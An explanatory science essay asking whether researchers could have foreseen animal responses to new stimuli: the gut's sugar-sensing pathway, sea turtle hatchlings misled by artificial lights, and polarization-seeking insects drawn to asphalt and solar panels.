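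Researchers also disagree about which chemical neuropod cells use to pass on the sugar signal. Buchanan and colleagues found that it was glutamate. Drugs that block glutamate receptors, delivered into the gut, cut the preference for sucrose from 82% to 44%, while a drug that blocks the hormone CCK had no effect. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the same CCK blocker abolished nearly all the responses to sugar in vagal neurons, while glutamate blockers did nothing. One study measured preference and the other neural activity, but their results lead to opposite predictions about whether a CCK blocker would reduce an animal's preference for sugar.

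Li's team also found that the vagal neurons activated by sugar respond to fat and amino acids too. Tan and colleagues had described the circuit as dedicated to glucose, after testing it mainly with sugars, sweeteners and salt. Someone who took that description literally would not have expected fat to act through the same neurons. Silencing a group of vagal neurons that included these stopped mice from developing a preference for either sugar or fat.

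### What is known about people

Charles Zuker, who heads the laboratory where Tan worked, believes that humans have essentially the same pathway, according to HHMI, the medical research institute that supports his work. The direct evidence for this is thin. Buchanan and colleagues grew gut tissue from one human donor and found that it released glutamate in response to sugar but not to sucralose. This suggests that the human gut can distinguish sugar from sucralose, but not that this affects what people choose.

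In *Postingestive reward acts through behavioral reinforcement and is conserved in obesity* (2024), researchers paired flavours with maltodextrin, a carbohydrate made from starch, while controlling for its taste. People came to consume more of the paired flavours but did not rate them as more pleasant, so a forecast based on ratings would have missed the change. Berthoud and colleagues note that this kind of learning is harder to produce in people, especially adults, than in rodents. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* (2026) concludes that the rodent findings do not establish what determines children's food choices.

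*Neural Mechanisms and Alterations of Sweet Sensing* (2025) describes a brain-scan study in which volunteers could not taste the difference between matched solutions of sucrose and sucralose, but only sucrose activated midbrain areas involved in reward. In *Expectation Modulates Hedonic Experiences and Midbrain Responses to Sweet Flavor* (2026), people who expected sugar found an artificially sweetened drink more pleasant, and their midbrains responded to it more strongly. Mice in a two-bottle test cannot form expectations from labels, so their choices may not reliably predict what people buy.

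Tan and colleagues suggest that the gut pathway explains why decades of artificial sweeteners have done little to reduce sugar consumption. This explanation came after the fact, and habit, price and aftertaste could also be responsible. Their idea that a sweetener might satisfy people better if it activated both the tongue's receptor and the gut pathway is easier to test. Nakamura, Takahashi and Ohkuri (2026), in *A low-calorie rebaudioside D–glucose–sodium sweetener matches sucrose in palatability and neural responses*, tried a mixture designed to act on both the sweet receptor and SGLT1. It matched sucrose on both measures in 28 adults. But the volunteers tasted it during a brain scan, so the study doesn't show whether they would still choose it after drinking it for a week.

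### What the forecast left out

The account of the tongue was correct, but a mouse's choice on the second day also depends on its gut and on what it has learned. A simple way to write the attraction of a drink at time $t$ is

$$V(t) = s + g\,L(t),$$

where $s$ is the attraction of its sweetness, $g$ is the strength of its signal from the gut, and $L(t)$ is how much the animal has learned, which starts at 0 and rises towards 1. At the first sip $L$ is 0, so only sweetness counts. Two drinks with the same $s$ are then equally attractive, even if one has a large $g$ and the other has none. No number of first-sip tests could have revealed the difference.

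Researchers could still have predicted the later preference without knowing either mechanism. Rats and mice learn to prefer a flavour if it accompanies nutrients infused directly into the stomach. In 1995, six years before biologists identified the sweet receptor, Anthony Sclafani published a review of how laboratory animals learn food preferences. Records of behaviour were a better guide to this preference than an accurate description of the tongue. They were less useful for predicting which sugars would produce it, because the natural assumption was that animals were learning about calories.

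A forecaster can check for an unknown component by disabling the known one and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. Mice that could not taste sweetness still learned to prefer sugar, so something other than the sweet receptor had to be detecting it. Identifying it took many more experiments.

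## Could the hatchling turtles' crawl towards street lamps have been foreseen?

Chemists in 1878 had no basis for predicting the taste of saccharin, but biologists had good reason to expect that street lamps might draw hatchling turtles inland. By 1911 a biologist had reported that hatchlings crawl to a lantern. Yet the first known warning about street lamps dates from 1963, when hatchlings were already dying on a lit highway in Florida. Predicting the effect of the lamps required no knowledge of the hatchlings' eyes. That knowledge mattered more later, when people wanted to know which lamps do the least harm, and it has been a useful but unreliable guide to that question.

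### From a lantern to a lighting ordinance

In 1907 and 1908, Davenport Hooker of Yale experimented on loggerhead hatchlings in the Dry Tortugas, islands off Florida. He found that they head for the diffuse light of the horizon. When he shone a lantern at night into a pen of 50 to 75 hatchlings, they all crawled towards it and stayed in the lit area. In *All the Light They Can and Should Not See*, a history of turtle research and lighting rules in Florida, Ankersen and Gallagher (2024) say that these two findings still explain, in simplified form, how hatchlings find the sea and how lamps mislead them.

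Later biologists argued about what else guides the crawl. In 1922 George Parker of Harvard proposed that the slope of the beach and the broad, open horizon also matter. In 1947 Robert Daniel and Karl Smith gave less weight to the slope and thought the critical stimulus was light reflected from the breaking surf. John Hendrickson, working in Malaya and Sarawak, reported in 1958 that he could steer hatchlings in any direction with a flashlight. Archie Carr and Larry Ogren saw the same thing in leatherback hatchlings in Costa Rica a year later.

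In 1963 Robert McFarlane of the University of Florida described a nest in Fort Lauderdale, 30 feet from the surf and 100 feet from the coast road. About 95% of the hatchlings failed to find the water and died on the road. McFarlane blamed the glow of the city and a mercury-vapour street lamp. He described only one nest but wrote that anyone could count hundreds of carcasses along the shores of similar resorts, while few hatchlings died on unlit beaches nearby.

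Florida's population doubled between 1960 and 1980, and much of the growth was along this coast. In the 1970s a graduate student, Thomas Mann, surveyed six miles of beach and found that most hatchlings emerging near artificial lights went the wrong way, usually inland. Brevard County, which has one of the most important nesting beaches in the Western Hemisphere, asked residents in 1982 to turn off lights facing the shore while turtles were nesting and hatching. In 1985 it passed an enforceable ordinance requiring that most lights not be visible from the beach, that some fixtures be low, dim and shielded, and that windows facing the ocean be tinted.

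Blair Witherington, then a graduate student, was studying nests on that coast in the same year and found that fewer hatchlings lost their way after the county began to enforce the ordinance. The drop was what one would expect from Hooker's findings, though a before-and-after comparison on one stretch of coast can't rule out other causes. Other towns and counties copied the rules.

### Was there a warning before the deaths?

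The earliest case Ankersen and Gallagher record of hatchlings crawling to an artificial light is Hooker's lantern, so a strict forecast would have had to come before it. They mention no such forecast, and Hooker seems to have learned of the response by observing it.

The crawl towards street lamps was foreseeable, arguably from 1911. A street lamp is much like a lantern on a pole, so a reader of Hooker could have expected it to have the same effect. Some doubt remained because Hooker's turtles were in a pen, where the lantern may have had little competition from the view of the sea. Someone who agreed with Parker could have argued that on an open beach the slope and the horizon would still lead hatchlings to the water. Hendrickson's flashlight removed most of that doubt in 1958. By then the published evidence clearly suggested that street lamps would attract hatchlings, and most of Florida's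 coastal building boom was still to come.

As far as is known, nobody predicted the crawl towards street lamps before hatchlings died from it. Ankersen and Gallagher call McFarlane's note "perhaps the first alarm", and he wrote it after the deaths. One likely reason is that biologists used lanterns and flashlights to study how hatchlings find the sea, and worked on remote beaches where street lamps were not yet a concern.

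This makes the case quite similar to the one about caterpillars and foreign plants, where records of behaviour were enough because the new thing resembled something already on record. It also shows that a sound inference may achieve little by itself. After 1963 anyone could have predicted what would happen beside each new beach road, but 22 years passed before Brevard County's ordinance.

### How a hatchling finds the sea

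A council can't learn from records such as Hooker's whether a lamp will still mislead hatchlings under a full moon, or how much a tall dune would help. To predict these, a forecaster needs to know how hatchlings choose which way to crawl. Witherington, Martin and Trindell (2014) set out the evidence in *Understanding, Assessing, and Resolving Light-Pollution Problems on Sea Turtle Nesting Beaches*, a report for the state of Florida.

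Hatchlings rely almost entirely on sight to find the sea. If both eyes are covered, they circle or stay where they are. If they can't see the ocean horizon, they usually fail to head for the water, even when other signs of the sea should reach them.

A hatchling compares brightness over a field that is very wide but not very tall, so light near the horizon most affects which way it crawls. To measure the field's width, researchers surrounded hatchlings with artificial light arranged so that the brightest direction would differ between a narrow field and a wide one. The hatchlings crawled in the direction predicted by a field about 180 degrees wide. Researchers also placed lights at different heights and estimated that a loggerhead's field extends from about 10 degrees below the horizon to 30 degrees above it. In green turtles and olive ridleys, the field is only a few degrees tall.

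The hatchling then turns until it faces the brightest direction. Biologists have two accounts of how it does this. In one, each eye contains many detectors that compare light from different directions, and the hatchling turns until the two eyes are in balance. In the other, both eyes work as a single array that picks out the brightest direction at once. Experiments haven't shown which account is right, but a forecaster doesn't need to know, because both predict a crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon.

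On an unlit beach, the view is brightest over the sea, where the sky is open down to the water, while dunes and plants darken the view inland. Witherington (2022), in *Why Are Lights on the Beach Bad for Sea Turtles?*, explains that the moon seldom changes this, even when it shines over the land, because it is usually well above the horizon and the atmosphere scatters its light, which brightens the view in every direction. A lamp looks bright because it is close, but it is too weak to light up the rest of the scene, so nearly all its light comes from one side.

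In an invented example, a hatchling on a dark night receives 100 units of light from the seaward half of its view and 40 from the landward half. A lamp behind the beach adds 80 units to the landward half. A high moon is outside the hatchling's field of view, but its scattered light makes both halves 2.5 times as bright. For simplicity, the hatchling can only go straight out to sea or straight inland.

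| | Light from seaward | Light from landward | Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark night | 100 | 40 | Sea |
| Dark night with lamp | 100 | 120 | Inland |
| High moon | 250 | 100 | Sea |
| High moon with lamp | 250 | 180 | Sea |

The same lamp misleads hatchlings on a dark night but not under the moon. *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County* reports field records from Florida in which hatchlings went astray more often on nights with less moonlight. The records cover 1,048 nests from which hatchlings emerged between 2018 and 2023, and 36% of those nests had hatchlings that went astray.

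Hatchlings respond to shape as well as brightness, turning away from dark, tall or patterned shapes. In experiments that set the two cues against each other, green turtle and loggerhead hatchlings moved away from black and white stripes and towards an evenly lit area, even when the striped side was brighter. In a more recent field test, hatchlings preferred the lowest visible horizon, which was not always the brightest.

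It is hard to say how much hatchlings need these shapes. In one experiment, loggerheads wearing wax-paper goggles, which blur everything, still found the sea. In another, Witherington put loggerheads in clear cylinders on an east-facing beach while the moon was setting over the land behind them. Those with a clear view headed for the sea, but those whose cylinders he had covered with wax paper headed roughly towards the moon. So a low moon can mislead a hatchling that has only brightness to guide it, and shapes seem to matter most when the brightest direction is not the sea.

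A lamp on land creates such a conflict. On a beach in Gabon, the dark outlines of stranded logs and eroded banks often offset the pull of artificial lights, especially under a full moon, but overall the lights had the stronger effect. The cues also suggest that raising a dark barrier between the lamps and the nests could help without any change to the lamps. In Pinellas County, nests on the upper part of the beach, closest to the dunes and buildings, were less likely to have stray hatchlings than nests halfway down. The dunes and buildings may hide some of the lamps from hatchlings close to them, although the survey didn't test this.

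### Choosing lamps by wavelength

Coastal towns usually want some light on their roads, so they need lamps that people can see by and hatchlings ignore. In the late 1960s researchers placed coloured filters in front of lights and found that green turtle hatchlings were much more attracted to blue light than to red. Witherington and colleagues think this makes sense because sea turtles spend most of their lives under water, which filters out red light.

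A forecaster could then compare lamps by sensor weighting, which multiplies a lamp's output by an animal's sensitivity at each wavelength. But the result depends on how that sensitivity is measured. Electrical recordings from the eyes of green turtles showed that red light has to be about 100 times as intense as blue to produce an equal response. When hatchlings chose between the two colours, red had to be about 600 times as intense to be equally attractive. A forecast based on the recordings alone would therefore have overestimated the attractiveness of red light relative to blue about sixfold. The difference between the eye's response and the animal's attraction was largest for yellow-orange light. Green turtles see yellow light well but are not much attracted to it, so something after the eye's first response to light must reduce its effect.

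This was encouraging for towns, because people see well by yellow light. Witherington and Bjorndal (1991), in *Influences of artificial lighting on the seaward orientation of hatchling loggerhead turtles*, tested whether this held for lamps a town could buy. They marked out a circle of sand 8 metres across on a Florida beach and divided its edge into 32 segments. A lamp stood 4 metres outside the circle, at a right angle to the direction of the sea. In each trial they released 30 hatchlings, each from a different clutch, at the centre and recorded their positions after five minutes. They tested five types of lamp at high and low intensity, and ran trials without a lamp.

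With no lamp, the hatchlings crawled, on average, straight towards the sea. White quartz lamps drew them furthest off course. Red-tinted bulbs and high-pressure sodium lamps, which were common street lamps, also shifted their average direction. Low-pressure sodium lamps, which emit almost pure yellow light and looked like the best choice for a beach road, did too. At low intensity, the low-pressure lamps left the hatchlings no more scattered than in the dark, but still changed their average direction.

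Only one of the ten combinations, the yellow-tinted bulb at high intensity, left the hatchlings' average direction unchanged. The same bulb at low intensity drew them off course, and dimming didn't improve the average direction with any of the five types. Someone who assumed a dimmer lamp is always safer would have predicted the opposite.

### What the simple account missed

Loggerheads in Florida crawl away from yellow light that is at least about as bright as a full moon or the sky at dawn, but are weakly attracted to dimmer yellow light. This explains why the brighter yellow bulb was safer. It also explains why, when Witherington added bright yellow light to a light that attracted loggerheads, the combination was brighter but less attractive, which is impossible under the simple account.

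In the sensor-weighting sum, no wavelength can lower the total, so extra light can never make a lamp less attractive. To describe these loggerheads, a forecaster would have to give yellow light a negative weight, but only above a certain intensity. Nothing in the earlier work on green turtles suggested this, and Witherington and colleagues call the response unexpected.

One after-the-fact explanation for loggerheads' aversion to yellow light is that the sun and moon look yellower when they are low, so an animal that isn't attracted to yellow is less likely to follow a rising or setting moon. But when Kerstin Fritsches repeated the experiment with loggerheads from eastern Australia, these turtles were attracted to wavelengths from ultraviolet to 600 nanometres, which includes yellow. The moon over Queensland is just as yellow when it sets, so if the aversion evolved as protection against following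 it, Australian loggerheads should have the same aversion.

A lighting rule that works for one population of loggerheads may not work for another. Florida's guidance allows shielded lamps that emit only wavelengths of 560 nanometres or longer. A shielded lamp at 580 nanometres would meet that standard, but while bright light of that colour repels Florida loggerheads, it attracts those in eastern Australia. Marangoni, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Impacts of artificial light at night in marine ecosystems*, expect the wavelengths and intensities that cause problems to vary within and among species.

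A person also cannot tell from a lamp's apparent colour how strongly it will attract hatchlings. A mixture of green light at 525 nanometres and red light at 645 nanometres looks yellow to people, but it attracts hatchlings strongly, while a pure yellow lamp would attract them only weakly.

Intensity can also override colour. Experiments in the 1960s had already shown that light of an unattractive colour can draw hatchlings if it is bright enough. Later tests found that in dim light, loggerheads head towards light of every wavelength, including yellow. Their retinas contain both rods and cones, and animals with both commonly lose colour vision in dim light, so an aversion that depends on colour may stop working. This could help explain why the sodium and red-tinted lamps shifted hatchlings in 1991, though the lamps' spectra may also have contributed.

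Adult turtles also behaved unexpectedly. After nesting, a female has to find her way back to the sea. Experiments with blindfolds suggested that she turns until the light reaching her two eyes is balanced, much as a hatchling may do. If so, lamps should mislead adults about as often as hatchlings. Some adults do crawl inland, and cars have killed several, but this happens far less often than with hatchlings on the same beaches, and the brightness account doesn't explain why.

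Lamps affect adult turtles mainly by keeping them in the water. In an experiment with portable lamps on nesting beaches, loggerheads and green turtles avoided stretches lit by white mercury-vapour lamps but showed no detectable response to low-pressure sodium lamps. A town that switched from mercury-vapour to low-pressure sodium might therefore get more nests on a beach where the lamps still draw hatchlings off course, though less strongly than before.

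### Amber and red LEDs

Manufacturers now sell amber and red LEDs as "turtle-friendly", a prediction based on the work with wavelengths. Robertson, Booth and Limpus (2016) say in *An assessment of 'turtle-friendly' lights on the sea-finding behaviour of loggerhead turtle hatchlings* that nobody had tested it. They tried an amber LED peaking at 620 nanometres and a red one peaking at 640 on loggerhead hatchlings in eastern Australia. Contrary to their expectations, the amber light disrupted the crawl, most of all when there was no moon. The red light was less disruptive, but some hatchlings still went astray when it was within 4 metres of them. It was also less intense than the amber light, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to colour. Adding more lamps increased the disruption.

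King, Hofmeister and colleagues (2025), in *To sea in the dark*, tested real street lamps on loggerheads from the same coast. They mounted the lamps almost 5 metres above the sand, 25 to 100 metres from the release point and off to one side. They ran each trial with about 50 hatchlings, on nights around the new moon, and counted a lamp as suitable if at least 90% of the hatchlings went towards the sea.

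| Lamp | 25 m | 50 m | 75 m | 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (625 nm), four lamps of 54 W | Suitable | Suitable | Suitable | Not tested |
| Amber, 24 W | Unsuitable | Suitable | Suitable | Suitable |
| White (2500 K), 40 W | Unsuitable | Suitable | Suitable | Suitable |
| White (2700 K), 24 W | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Suitable | Suitable |
| White (3000 K), 24 W | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Suitable | Suitable |
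| White (3000 K), 70 W | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Suitable |

(The figures in kelvin describe how warm or cool a white lamp looks, with lower figures looking yellower.)

The red lamp did best, as expected from the work on wavelengths. At the highest intensities it measurably shifted the hatchlings' direction, but not enough to stop them from reaching the seaward side. The amber lamp did less well than hoped, drawing 37% of the loggerheads at 25 metres. By the 90% standard it was no better than the yellowest white lamp, which used more power. Intensity also mattered, since the stronger of the two 3000 K lamps was still unsuitable at 75 metres.

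The standard is fairly lenient. A lamp can pass even if it sends one hatchling in ten the wrong way, and several lamps in the table passed despite a statistically clear change in the hatchlings' direction. King and colleagues also ran the trials in a fixed order and reused hatchlings within a night, so tiredness or earlier trials may have affected some results.

Red light peaking at 625 nanometres did little to disrupt the crawl in these trials, although amber light peaking at 620 had disrupted it in the earlier ones. The 5-nanometre difference in peak wavelength is unlikely to be the main reason the results differed. The earlier lights may have been closer, looked brighter to the hatchlings, or emitted a wider range of wavelengths. Peak wavelength alone is therefore not enough to predict a lamp's effect.

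The amber lamp also affected species differently. King and colleagues tested it on flatback turtles from only one clutch. More than 90% went seaward even at 25 metres, the distance at which it had drawn over a third of the loggerheads.

Witherington and colleagues offer a rule for making decisions without such tests. If a person standing on the beach can see an artificial light, it is likely to cause problems for turtles. The rule is crude, but it avoids most of these difficulties. It doesn't depend on a particular species, population or colour, and hiding a lamp removes its direct pull whatever its spectrum.

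### After hatchlings reach the water

The account of the crawl covers only the journey down the beach. In the sea, hatchlings also steer by wave direction and the Earth's magnetic field, so lamps might have stopped affecting them there.

*Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit* reports a 2014 experiment at a remote beach in Western Australia. The researchers glued acoustic transmitters to 40 green turtle hatchlings and tracked them through a grid of 36 underwater receivers. Half swam in natural darkness and half with a 400-watt lamp shining from a moored boat. With the lamp on, 88% of the tracks led towards it, and one hatchling reached it, swam back to shore and then set off again. Hatchlings took an average of 19.5 minutes to leave the grid with the lamp on, compared with 15.8 minutes in the dark, and this delay is dangerous because many predators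 hunt close to the beach.

This was the first experimental evidence that lamps attract wild hatchlings after they enter the sea, but the attraction was foreseeable. Laboratory work published in 1987 had shown that hatchlings swim towards light. The response was so dependable that *Magnetic orientation by hatchling loggerhead sea turtles* used it to check that each animal was fit to take part, and replaced the few that failed to swim towards a dim bulb. People had also often seen wild hatchlings circling lights at the surface. Whether a lamp could compete with waves and currents in open water remained uncertain.

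A lamp at sea can change the course of swimming hatchlings, but it doesn't always. Wilson, Pendoley and colleagues (2022), in *Response of turtle hatchlings to light emitting diodes at sea*, tested flatback hatchlings with white LEDs of 10 to 120 watts. When the lamp lay in the direction the hatchlings usually swim, it made no difference to their course. When it lay to one side, their courses became more variable, but the average direction changed only at the highest intensity. Each group had only about half a dozen hatchlings, and predators took some of them, so the study could easily have missed weaker effects.

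A lamp on a jetty or an anchored boat would harm hatchlings after they reach the water, when they gather around it instead of swimming out to sea. A forecaster who considered only the crawl would miss this and judge the lamp harmless, or even helpful, because it brightens the seaward horizon. Surveys of tracks in the sand would seem to confirm that judgment, since every track would lead to the water.

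## Did knowing how insects find water predict what they do at solar panels?

Biologists knew how some insects find water before solar panels became common, whereas they knew that turtle hatchlings crawl towards lanterns decades before they understood why. In the 1980s a biologist found that these insects recognise water by a property of the light it reflects. Anyone who knew the physics could work out that a panel would look like water to them. It has been harder to predict which changes to a panel will keep the insects away.

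### Why a dark panel can look like water

Light is a wave whose electric field vibrates at right angles to the direction of travel. In direct sunlight, the field vibrates equally in all directions at right angles to the light's path. Light is polarized when one direction of vibration dominates, and its degree of polarization runs from 0% (unpolarized) to 100% (all the vibrations line up). Many insects can tell polarized from unpolarized light, a difference people can hardly see without special glasses.

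A smooth, level surface reflects light that vibrates horizontally more readily than other light, so the reflected light is partly polarized. At one angle, called Brewster's angle, it is completely polarized. The incoming light makes electric charges in the material vibrate, and these charges produce the reflected ray. A vibrating charge gives off no light along the line of its own vibration. At Brewster's angle, the reflected ray is at right angles to the ray that enters the material. Light with no horizontal vibration then makes the charges vibrate along the line the reflected ray would take, so the surface reflects none of it.

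The size of the angle follows from the law of refraction. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the refractive indices of air and the material, which express how much each slows light. Because the two outgoing rays are at right angles, the ray inside the material makes an angle of $90^\circ - \theta$ with the perpendicular. Therefore

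$$n_1 \sin\theta = n_2 \sin(90^\circ - \theta) = n_2 \cos\theta, \quad\text{so}\quad \tan\theta = \frac{n_2}{n_1}.$$

The refractive index of air is almost exactly 1. Water has an index of 1.33, which gives an angle of about 53 degrees, and ordinary glass has an index of about 1.5, which gives about 56 degrees. The difference hardly matters to an insect, because at 53 degrees the light reflected from glass is still about 98% polarized.

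The panel also has to be dark. Suppose 100 units of sunlight strike a sheet of glass at Brewster's angle. The surface reflects about 7 units, all horizontally polarized, and the rest enters the glass. If black solar cells underneath reflect only 1 unit of unpolarized light, 7/8 of the total reflected light, or 88%, is polarized. If a white backing reflects 50 units, the figure drops to 7/57, or 12%.

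Ponds and streams also send back some light from below the surface, and ripples tilt the surface, so the light coming off them is less strongly horizontally polarized. *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* (Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) gives a degree of polarization of 30% to 70% for natural water and 80% to 99% for many artificial surfaces. An insect that looks for strong horizontal polarization may therefore prefer a panel to a pond.

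### Oil lakes and asphalt roads

In the 1980s Rudolf Schwind studied how a water insect sees water. By 1995 his choice experiments in the field had shown that many species find water by polarotaxis, movement guided by the polarization of light.

People had seen insects make this kind of mistake much earlier. A 1930 report describes mayflies laying eggs on a wet road bridge over the river Tisza in Hungary, and entomologists in 1958 and 1964 described water insects landing on glass panes, car roofs and wet streets. Polarization explains these cases after the fact, but it is a good explanation because the evidence for it came from studying how insects find water.

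When Iraqi forces left Kuwait in 1991, they left behind hundreds of blown-up oil wells and pipelines, and the spilled oil formed lakes in the desert. Discover's *Dragonfly death traps* describes how Gábor Horváth, a biophysicist, and Jochen Zeil, a biologist, studied the light these lakes reflect. In 1996 they reported that dragonflies died trying to touch the oil or lay eggs in it. They too were explaining something already seen. But the attraction could have been predicted, because crude oil is dark and smooth and Schwind's early work was already published. Fossils also gave reason to expect it. Natural tar seeps in California and Ukraine had trapped many water insects during the ice ages, so shiny black surfaces other than water were not entirely new to insects.

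It was harder to predict that mayflies would lay their eggs on dry roads. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics had watched mayflies from a mountain creek near Budapest do this every year for a decade before they published *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (1998). Each female lays a packet of 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all the eggs die on the road. Mayflies don't lay eggs on landmarks, so the behavior didn't fit some entomologists' view that they used roads as landmarks for swarming. Nor could it be the shine of wet asphalt, which other entomologists blamed, because these roads were dry.

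To find out what attracted the mayflies, Kriska and colleagues laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted landings.

| Surface | Brightness (foil = 100) | Degree of polarization | Mayflies attracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23 | 55% | Very many |
| Dry asphalt | 26 | 31% | Many |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 18 | 15% | A few |
| Matt black cloth | 24 | 9% | Almost none |
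| Shiny white plastic | 98 | 8% | Almost none |
| Aluminium foil | 100 | 3% | Almost none |

At the peak of one evening, 166 mayflies landed within 30 seconds on a patch of black plastic 10 centimetres square, and none landed on equal patches of white plastic or foil. They ignored the brightest surfaces, so brightness was not attracting them. Darkness alone could not explain the choice either, because matt black cloth about as dark as the black plastic did not attract them. The black and white sheets were made of the same plastic and did not differ in temperature, which ruled out smell and heat. The swarm followed the black plastic when the researchers lifted it and carried it level, but not when they held it upright, so that its reflections were no longer horizontally polarized.

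The literature before this study might well have led someone to predict, wrongly, that mayflies from a mountain creek would ignore the road. Schwind had suggested in 1991 that insects of running water may not use polarization, because waves weaken and distort it. He had also observed that water insects often land, find the place unsuitable and leave, but these mayflies stayed and laid their eggs.

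### Solar panels and the white grid

By 1998, Kriska and colleagues had concluded that mayflies prefer darker, smoother asphalt, and a solar panel is a sheet of glass over dark cells. Horváth and five colleagues confirmed that panels attract insects in field experiments published in 2010. According to a summary on the blog Storiented (2010), the panels reflected almost completely polarized light at Brewster's angle, and the insects most attracted were mayflies, stoneflies, horseflies and long-legged flies. The attraction was clearly foreseeable from the asphalt findings, but it is less clear whether anyone predicted it before seeing insects on a panel.

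The team also tested white borders and a white grid as a remedy. Panels with them were 10 to 26 times less attractive to insects than panels without them, according to Storiented's summary. The lines are thin, so the panels lose little output. Enviweb, a Czech environmental news site, reports a loss of about 1.8% for the panel in the study. Later papers by members of the team put the loss from such grids at about 1%, or 1% to 5% depending on the width and spacing of the lines.

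The grid has too little white to work simply because white surfaces barely polarize light, though it is often explained that way. In the example above, covering 1.8% of the black panel with white lines would lower the overall degree of polarization only from 88% to about 79%, which is still more than most natural water. A forecaster who added up the light from the whole panel would have expected the grid to do almost nothing. The pattern itself must matter, perhaps because an insect sees many small dark patches instead of one sheet of water. Horseflies also tend to avoid black-and-white stripes like a zebra's, which fits this idea. Explaining the effect requires some knowledge of how the insect's brain deals with patterns, in addition to the physics of reflection.

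### Matte glass and rose petals

Some solar panels have roughened or coated glass, which reflects less light and lets more reach the cells. Száz, Mihályi and colleagues (2016), in *Polarized light pollution of matte solar panels*, reasoned that these panels should also reflect less horizontally polarized light, and predicted that they would be less attractive to horseflies, mayflies and non-biting midges. They published the prediction with the results, so no earlier document proves that it came first. But it was wrong for two of the three groups, so they probably didn't write it afterwards to fit the results.

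The researchers compared shiny and matte glass over black card. On a sunny horse farm, horseflies touched or landed on the shiny glass more than five times as often as the matte glass, as predicted. In the other test, at dusk on the road beside the creek where Kriska and colleagues had worked, midges visited the two surfaces about equally, and mayflies were four times as numerous on the matte glass.

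Száz and colleagues suggest that the matte glass looked like calmer water, which some mayflies prefer for their larvae. The direction of polarization varies from place to place on a rippled surface, and under an overcast sky it varied slightly less on the matte glass (a standard deviation of 6.6 to 7.7 degrees) than on the shiny glass (7.1 to 8.0 degrees). The study did not test whether mayflies can detect so small a difference. The horseflies were also in sunshine and the mayflies in shade, so the results can't show how much of the difference in their behavior is due to the insects and how much to the light.

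A record of the mayflies' behaviour would have predicted their response better. *Unexpected Attraction of Polarotactic Water-Leaving Insects to Matt Black Car Surfaces* describes an experiment at the same site in May 2013, two years before the test with panels, in which the same kinds of mayfly preferred matt car paint to shiny black paint. Someone who expected them to treat matt glass like matt paint would have been right.

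Fritz, Horváth and colleagues (2020), in *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution*, tested a much rougher surface, a clear plastic layer that copied the tightly packed microscopic cones on rose petals. They expected the cones to scatter light so widely that insects would no longer mistake the surface for water. Mayflies landed on smooth black plastic about 25 times as often as on the petal texture, and horseflies about 12 times as often. The insects returned when the same texture was covered with a smooth sheet of glass, so the rough surface had kept them away, not the colour or material underneath.

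This forecast was correct, but the measurements don't entirely support the reasoning behind it. Researchers commonly assume that mayflies and horseflies take a surface for water if the light it reflects is more than 15% polarized and the polarization is within 10 degrees of horizontal. Under the open sky at the mayfly site, the light reflected by the petal texture was horizontally polarized and about 40% polarized. By that rule, mayflies should have taken it for water, but it attracted none, even when it was the only test surface on the road.

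Under an overcast sky, reflections from the matte glass were 38% to 52% polarized in green light, and the glass attracted more mayflies than shiny glass did. The two experiments used different mayfly species and measured the light under different conditions, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, someone who knew only that reflections from a new coating were about 40% polarized could not tell whether it would attract or repel mayflies.

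Fritz and colleagues also simulated sunlight falling on many variations of the cones. Nearly all of these would meet the rule for water from less than a tenth of viewing directions. An insect circling over such a surface would see the polarization change, which may be why horseflies in full sunshine ignored the cones. Manufacturers could use such simulations to screen new textures, but would still have to test the promising ones on several kinds of insect in sun and shade.

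### Dragonflies that showed little preference

Horizontally polarized light attracts more than 300 species of water insect, including dragonflies. In 1998, Horváth and two colleagues reported choice experiments in which dragonflies were more attracted to crude oil than to water. From this, one might expect other dragonflies, and their relatives the damselflies, to prefer any strongly polarizing surface.

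Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues tested this in western Mexico with four metal trays. Two were painted dark green and polarized light by up to about 80%. The other two had a shiny steel base and polarized it by only about 20%. One tray of each kind held water and the other was dry, to separate the effect of polarization from that of water. The researchers set out the trays at 20 sites beside streams, pools and other natural water, in four localities that ranged from a nature reserve without cars to a town with 257. Cars also polarize light, so the researchers predicted that insects from places with many cars would be less attracted to the polarizing trays, because selection might already have removed insects drawn to such surfaces.

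The researchers recorded 136 individuals of 17 species at the trays. Two of the four most common species showed no preference for any tray. A third, a dragonfly, was somewhat more active in one of the localities with more cars, but did not clearly prefer one kind of tray. The fourth, a damselfly, was slightly more active at the green trays, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. It often perches on plants, so it may also have been responding to the colour. The predicted difference between localities did not appear.

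These results are too weak to show that dragonflies ignore polarization. The trays were small and stood half a metre from real water. All but six of the insects were males, which visit water to hold territories and find mates, whereas females choose where to lay eggs. None of the four common species occurred in all four localities, so the localities are hard to compare. Still, the study is evidence against forecasting from polarization alone. Dragonflies may also judge a site by its size, depth, temperature or smell, and Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues suggest that these cues may outweigh polarization when good water is nearby.

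The only insects found dead were beetles and a water bug on the dry steel tray. The steel polarized light weakly, so a forecaster would have expected this tray to be one of the safest. But the tray reached 51.6°C, and the heat probably killed them.

### From attraction to harm

Counts of landings may overstate the harm that working panels do to some insects. Most of these experiments used horizontal surfaces, but panels in Hungary, for example, produce the most power when tilted by 30 degrees. Horváth, Pereszlényi and colleagues (2020), in *Horsefly reactions to black surfaces*, caught horseflies on sticky black boards set at different angles. The horizontal board caught 581 males and the vertical one caught 6. The number of females also fell as the boards became steeper, but rose again on the vertical board, probably because females look for animals to bite as well as for water, and an upright,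 dark, shiny surface resembles an animal's flank.

Heat also shortens visits. Horseflies landed just as often on surfaces hotter than 58°C, a temperature panels can easily reach in use, but stayed for no more than about a second. Heat probably protects mayflies that swarm at dusk less, because panels cool as the sun goes down.

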